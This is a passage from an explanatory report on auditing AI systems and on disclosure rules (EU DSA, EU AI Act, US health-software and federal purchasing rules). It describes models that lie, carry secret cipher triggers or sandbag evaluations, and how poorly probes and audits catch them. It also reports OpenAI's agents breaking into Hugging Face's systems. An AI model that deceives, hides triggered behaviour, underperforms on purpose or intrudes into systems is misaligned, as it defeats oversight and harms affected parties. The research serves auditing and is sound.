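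For lie detection, adding one hidden layer to a probe helped more than adding thousands of training transcripts. A probe with one hidden layer trained on 100 transcripts reached an area under the curve of 0.92, while one with no hidden layers trained on 3,000 transcripts reached 0.90. A probe with one hidden layer trained on 3,000 transcripts reached 0.98.

The models behind these averages differed widely. With only the text of the replies, the area was 0.91 for Google's Gemma, and full access added 0.08. For Mistral's model, the area was 0.78, and full access added 0.21. Mistral's model was also the only one for which deeper layers kept helping and more data could replace access. A regulator who tested only Gemma might therefore require too little access.

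The probes were much worse at detecting unfamiliar lies. They were trained on replies in which a system prompt told the model to deceive. With the most data and full access, they averaged 0.99 on lies of that kind and 0.67 on others, so an auditor who relied on the first figure would badly overestimate the detector. On one kind, in which a model chose a different answer under pressure, results for Llama and Mistral's model fell to around chance, and access to hidden layers made the probes slightly worse. The probes may partly have learned to detect the instruction to lie.

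Some results are also optimistic because the contour plots show the best of 64 runs on the test data, which a real auditor couldn't choose. But better methods might get more from the same access. Goyal and colleagues gave their probes activations but neither the weights nor the training data, so the study doesn't show what those would add.

### Secret triggers and deliberate underperformance

In these experiments, testing outputs was enough when the auditor could make the behaviour appear and trust the model's answers. The first condition fails when the behaviour has a secret trigger. Shenoy and colleagues built nine models that answered harmful requests written in a cipher but otherwise behaved normally. An auditor who didn't know the cipher could question such a model indefinitely without seeing the behaviour. With the researchers' add-on attached, a summary of the model's replies revealed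 in 58 per cent of attempts that the model would comply with harmful requests. This happened at least once for seven of the nine models, though the summaries never mentioned the cipher.

The method that subtracts weights can also detect triggers. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* reports that the method stopped up to 100 per cent of triggered requests in some test models, with false alarms below 1 per cent. This doesn't show which method is better, because the figure counts individual requests, whereas Minder and colleagues scored descriptions of whole models.

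Access to internals doesn't guarantee a successful audit either. In the sandbagging game, the auditors had to find models that deliberately did badly on certain tests. A low score looks the same whether a model can't do a task or is holding back. Shenoy and colleagues report that ten methods, including probes and further training, failed to identify these models reliably. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* notes that some internal methods looked promising afterwards, but by then the researchers knew which models were sandbagging. The add-on later produced claims of sandbagging in 33 per cent of replies from two of these models, compared with 16 per cent from similar models that weren't sandbagging. A result like that could justify investigating a model further, but not concluding that it is sandbagging.

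Outside investigators often have much less access than the auditors in these experiments. *Frontier AI Auditing* sets out four levels of assurance, of which only the highest lets auditors rule out serious deception by the company. It describes the top two levels as not yet feasible. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Three researchers carried out the only external investigation. Goyal and colleagues report that they had six days at OpenAI's offices and seven agreed questions, and could not query the main model involved.

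## Laws that require settings to be disclosed

The three researchers who investigated OpenAI's agents could ask only the questions the company had agreed to. A law can require disclosure without the company's agreement. Two sets of rules in the European Union and two in the United States require some disclosure about AI systems, but none requires companies to publish thresholds, ranking weights or model weights.

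| Rules | What companies must disclose | To whom | Numbers included |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act | The main parameters of a recommender system; on request, its design and logic, and data for studying risks | Users; regulators and approved researchers | Error rates of automated moderation |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Technical documentation; instructions for use | Authorities; organisations that use the system | Accuracy |
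| US health software rule, until 28 December 2026 | 31 facts about each predictive tool | Hospitals and clinicians | Performance in validation |
| US purchasing memorandum | Usage policy, model card and user guides; system prompts if the agency asks | Federal agencies | Test scores, if the card gives them or the agency asks |

The numbers in the last column measure how a system performs. An auditor who wanted its settings would usually have to request them separately.

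### Main parameters in plain language

Article 27 of the Digital Services Act requires online platforms to set out the "main parameters" of their recommender systems in their terms and conditions, in plain language (Prighter, *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*). Platforms must include the most significant criteria and any options users have to change these parameters. "Parameter" here means a kind of information, such as a user's watch history or location. *DSA decoded 10 algorithmic transparency under the DSA*, a guide by the law firm Freshfields, explains that platforms must state the relative importance of these parameters but need not list every one.

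Suppose X wrote that it ranks posts by how likely the viewer is to interact with them, and that a reply counts for much more than a like. This statement would be true of both published lists of ranking weights, even though the change between them reversed the order of the two invented posts, A and B. A user who read the statement in both years could not tell from it that the weights had changed.

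Such a statement can still leave out something it should include, and an auditor with the code could check for this. Bekavac and Mayer argue that X's selection of "evergreen" posts for extra routes into the feed would plausibly count as a main parameter if those routes are switched on. X would then have to mention it.

Clayton Bax of Onyx Digital Intelligence reads Article 17 of the EU's Digital Services Act as entitling users to a statement of reasons when a platform makes their post less visible, including by lowering its rank. On that reading, X would in principle owe an explanation to a European user whose reply its spam system scored at zero. X's code can demote exempt accounts without a label, so those accounts would get no explanation if X generated its explanations from the labels on posts. Article 15 requires platforms to describe their automated moderation tools and give indicators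 of their accuracy and error rates.

Bax concludes that X did not break the Act by withholding its spam prompts, because none of these three articles requires disclosure of prompts, model weights or source code. This is his reading, not legal advice, but Bekavac and Mayer also note that the Act never mentions source code.

### What regulators and researchers can request

Platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must also assess and reduce the systemic risks their services create, including risks from the design of their recommender systems, and offer at least one feed that doesn't rely on profiling. Under Article 40, regulators can demand an explanation of a recommender system's design and logic, and approved researchers can request non-public data to study systemic risks. Bekavac and Mayer see nothing in the article that excludes source code from such a request.

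Verfassungsblog (2023) expected researchers' findings to help the independent auditors who check each large platform. The journal article *Regulating high-reach AI* (2024) argues that the effect of the new transparency rules depends on the bodies that oversee them. The X case supports this, because a user gets a general description of the feed, whereas a regulator could ask which ranking weights X was using on a particular date.

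Bekavac and Mayer base requests of this kind on several gaps in X's code. To find out whether the paid checkmark still increases a post's reach, a researcher would ask for the model's scores for matched posts, the production values of any settings that depend on the viewer's subscription, and the history of experiments with those settings. For the political labels, the researcher would ask whether X logs the counts for each viewer and which other systems receive them.

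The answers could have legal consequences. The Act bans advertisements based on profiling that uses sensitive data, such as political opinions. The European consumer organisation BEUC argues that X must label posts as advertising if it boosts them in return for a subscription.

Researchers can do little with their rights if a platform doesn't cooperate. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million for three breaches of the Act. One concerned researchers' access to data, and the others concerned X's archive of advertisements and its checkmark, which looks like a sign of verification although anyone can buy it. None of the breaches concerned ranking, so the decision gives little guidance on how detailed an explanation of the feed has to be. According to Bax, the Commission was still investigating X's recommender systems in August 2026. It has also opened a formal investigation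 into the risks of Grok in the EU.

### High-risk systems and general-purpose models

Most of the disclosure duties in the EU's AI Act concern systems it classes as high-risk, including some that police forces and welfare agencies use. The provider must write technical documentation and give it to the authorities on request. The documentation covers the system's general logic, the main design choices, what the system is meant to optimise and the relevance of its parameters. Organisations that use the system receive instructions, which must state its intended purpose, its accuracy and, where appropriate, how well it performs for particular groups.

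Instructions matter most when the user chooses the threshold. A police force that sets up a face search tool needs error rates for each group at each threshold, like those in the National Physical Laboratory's test. The Act doesn't prescribe a table of these rates, so a provider might try to comply by giving a few figures measured at one threshold.

None of these requirements applies yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that the EU has postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system.

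The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Grok. If a provider's documents are not enough to judge whether the provider complies, the Commission can evaluate the model itself and request access through an API or other technical means, including source code. API access may be enough to find frequent faults but not a behaviour with a secret trigger, so the usefulness of this power depends on how much access the Commission requests.

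### The sepsis model and the list of 31 facts

Hospitals that use the Epic Sepsis Model choose the threshold score at which it raises an alert. The model's accuracy varies between health systems, so a hospital can't calculate its false-alarm rate from the threshold alone or safely assume that another hospital's rate applies. It can estimate this rate better if it knows which patients the developer used to train and test the model, and whether the developer measured accuracy per hospital stay or per prediction.

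From January 2025, a US federal rule gave hospitals some of this information. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the Department of Health and Human Services, issued the rule. ONC also certifies electronic health record software, and hospitals need certified software to take part in some Medicare programmes. The rule covered tools that learn from training data and produce a prediction, classification, recommendation, evaluation or analysis, according to Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

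For each such tool, developers had to provide 31 "source attributes". Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) summarises what they covered:

- who built the tool and who paid for it
- its intended use and the patients it was meant for
- its known risks and limits
- the data it learned from
- how the developer validated it, and how well it performed
- how the developer would maintain and monitor it

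Developers also had to assess and manage the tools' risks. HHS (2023) said when it issued the rule that certified software supported care at more than 96 per cent of US hospitals. But ONC limited these duties to tools that a developer supplied as part of its own certified software, as the law firm Hooper Lundy explains. The developer did not have to produce the list for a model that a hospital added from another company.

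The list would have helped a hospital choose a sepsis tool and question its supplier. An outside auditor would still have needed the hospital's records of alerts and diagnoses to measure how often the tool raised false alarms there.

### Why the list is disappearing

In December 2025, ONC proposed abolishing the list, and it issued the final rule on 26 October 2026. From 28 December, developers no longer have to provide the source attributes or carry out the related risk management, according to National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification*. After many objections, ONC removed 14 of its 60 certification criteria instead of the 34 it had planned, but it still removed the list.

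ONC's main reason was that clinicians rarely looked at the information. This is weak evidence that nobody needed it, because ONC relied on reports from developers, who bore the cost of producing the information. The original rule also did little to show clinicians the information. A draft would have required the software to display it directly or through a link, but ONC dropped that wording after commenters said that too much information on screen makes software harder to use, according to DLA Piper's *HHS finalizes significant changes to the ONC Health IT Certification Program* (2023).

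The list also had readers other than clinicians. Nonalgorithmic reports that a large majority of the public comments on the list opposed its removal, and that some named hospitals' governance, purchasing and safety teams as its real users. These teams could compare a supplier's claims with the tool's later results. TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule* reports that the American Hospital Association asked ONC to keep the requirement. The association's members are the customers the list was meant to serve, so their support counts for more than the low number of views at the bedside.

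ONC also argued that the cost of compliance discouraged investment. HHS estimates savings of $1.55 billion, but that figure covers the whole rule and doesn't show how much the list cost. Hospitals probably won't see lower prices, since ONC's analysis assumes that developers will invest the savings in new technology, according to Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026).

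ONC's third argument was that the safety of algorithms falls to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which reviews medical devices, and to the federal rule against discrimination in health care. But many of these tools fall outside the FDA's review, according to Nonalgorithmic. That leaves only the discrimination rule, and a sepsis model that missed patients equally often in every group might well comply with it.

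Hospitals can still use their contracts to require suppliers to disclose the same 31 facts, and to disclose them again whenever a model is updated. A large hospital group could probably insist on this more easily than a small rural hospital. Commenters on the proposal also warned that developers might drop functions that are no longer required, then sell them as paid extras.

Records from a Medicare pilot called WISeR, published the day after the final rule, show how often clinicians overruled an AI system, which the disclosures on the list could not have shown. In the pilot, AI vendors in six states help decide whether Medicare should approve treatments in advance. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, obtained the records through a lawsuit. In Texas, the AI approved 62 per cent of requests, and the share rose to 84 per cent after clinicians reviewed them. If the clinicians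 left the AI's approvals alone, they reversed 22 of every 38 decisions not to approve, or about 58 per cent. The vendors earn part of their pay from savings on denials, an incentive that a disclosure about funding could have alerted an auditor to.

### What US agencies ask of language-model vendors

A buyer can demand disclosure as a condition of sale. In December 2025, the White House budget director told federal agencies what to request when they buy language models. His memorandum, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), carries out President Trump's order that such models be truthful and ideologically neutral.

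For every purchase, agencies must request the developer's acceptable use policy, user guides, a way for users to report outputs that break the two principles, and a card describing the model, system or data. The card usually summarises the training process, known risks and test scores.

An agency that decides it needs more information can ask for system prompts, the types of output that filters block, and the methods and results of the vendor's bias tests. If the vendor isn't the developer, the agency can also ask what the vendor has added, such as its own prompt, filters or further training. Vought tells agencies to avoid, where practicable, requiring sensitive technical data such as model weights.

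An agency that stopped at the first level might therefore see a model's score on a bias test but not an instruction that changed the model's political answers. An agency with the prompt and access to the model could measure the instruction's effect using its own questions, as the New York Times did with Grok, instead of relying on the vendor's results.

Even the optional disclosures may not describe the system an agency uses. A prompt supplied before purchase would not include instructions that other code attaches by mistake, as xAI says happened with Grok. Vendors also change prompts after a sale. Vought suggests that agencies consider asking for new disclosures when a vendor adds enhancements, features or components, but it is unclear whether a new sentence in a prompt would count as one of these. Anthropic's length limits for Claude Code lasted only four days, so even monthly disclosures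 could have missed them.

Under the neutrality principle, developers must not intentionally build partisan judgements into a model's outputs unless the user prompts those judgements or can readily see them. A vendor that gives its model a politically sensitive instruction may therefore be safer if it shows users the instruction, as xAI does with the prompts it publishes.

The memorandum doesn't apply to national security systems, although Vought encourages agencies to follow it there. It also exempts models that agencies obtain under free open-source licences and AI that contractors use incidentally for their own administration. It expires after two years unless the budget office extends it.

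Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, criticises the memorandum for letting vendors evaluate themselves and giving existing contracts "a free pass". The first criticism is fair, since vendors supply the bias results and agencies don't have to verify them. The second goes too far, because Vought tells agencies to add the requirements to existing contracts where practicable, and at the latest before using an option to extend them. He also tells agencies to make compliance a contractual condition of eligibility and payment, so that they can end the contract if a vendor refuses to correct a violation.

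### Reasons for keeping settings secret

X and CNAF both defended secrecy by arguing that people who know the rules can get round them. The seriousness of this risk depends on which setting is disclosed. If the imaginary bank published its threshold of 80, a thief would gain little, because they couldn't calculate the score of a planned payment. The pharmacy rule would be far more useful to them, since it would tell them where to spend the money on a stolen card. If they had the model itself, they could try out invented payments until one scored below 80.

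The argument that disclosure enables gaming is much weaker when the people being scored can't easily change the inputs or have no reason to. A patient has nothing to gain by hiding sepsis from an alert, so the risk of gaming can't justify withholding the sepsis model's validation results from a hospital.

Bekavac and Mayer accept that full disclosure of moderation rules or safety thresholds would help coordinated groups evade them. They add that outsiders can't tell from X's release whether a particular omission is justified. Bax finds that the articles on main parameters and statements of reasons contain no exemption for disclosures that would help people game the system. For researchers' requests, Article 40 lets a platform seek an amendment if access would create significant security vulnerabilities. This defence is narrower than a general claim that openness helps bad actors, because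 the platform has to justify its objection to a particular request.

Protecting trade secrets is a better reason to withhold model weights than ranking weights. Anyone with a copy of a language model's weights could run the model without paying to train it. X's ranking weights, which X has now published, are of little use to a competitor without X's predictions.

Delaying disclosure can reduce the risk of gaming, but it also makes the disclosure less useful. For example, by the time outsiders read CNAF's old formulas, the coefficient for one disability benefit had apparently changed sign.

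Most of these objections apply much less to confidential access for a regulator than to publication. A regulator could run X's spam detector with the real prompts without showing them to spammers. The public would then depend on the regulator to look in time. The UK's data protection regulator learned of the bias in police face searches long after police chiefs did, and NHTSA first met Tesla about the rolling stop feature more than a year after its release.
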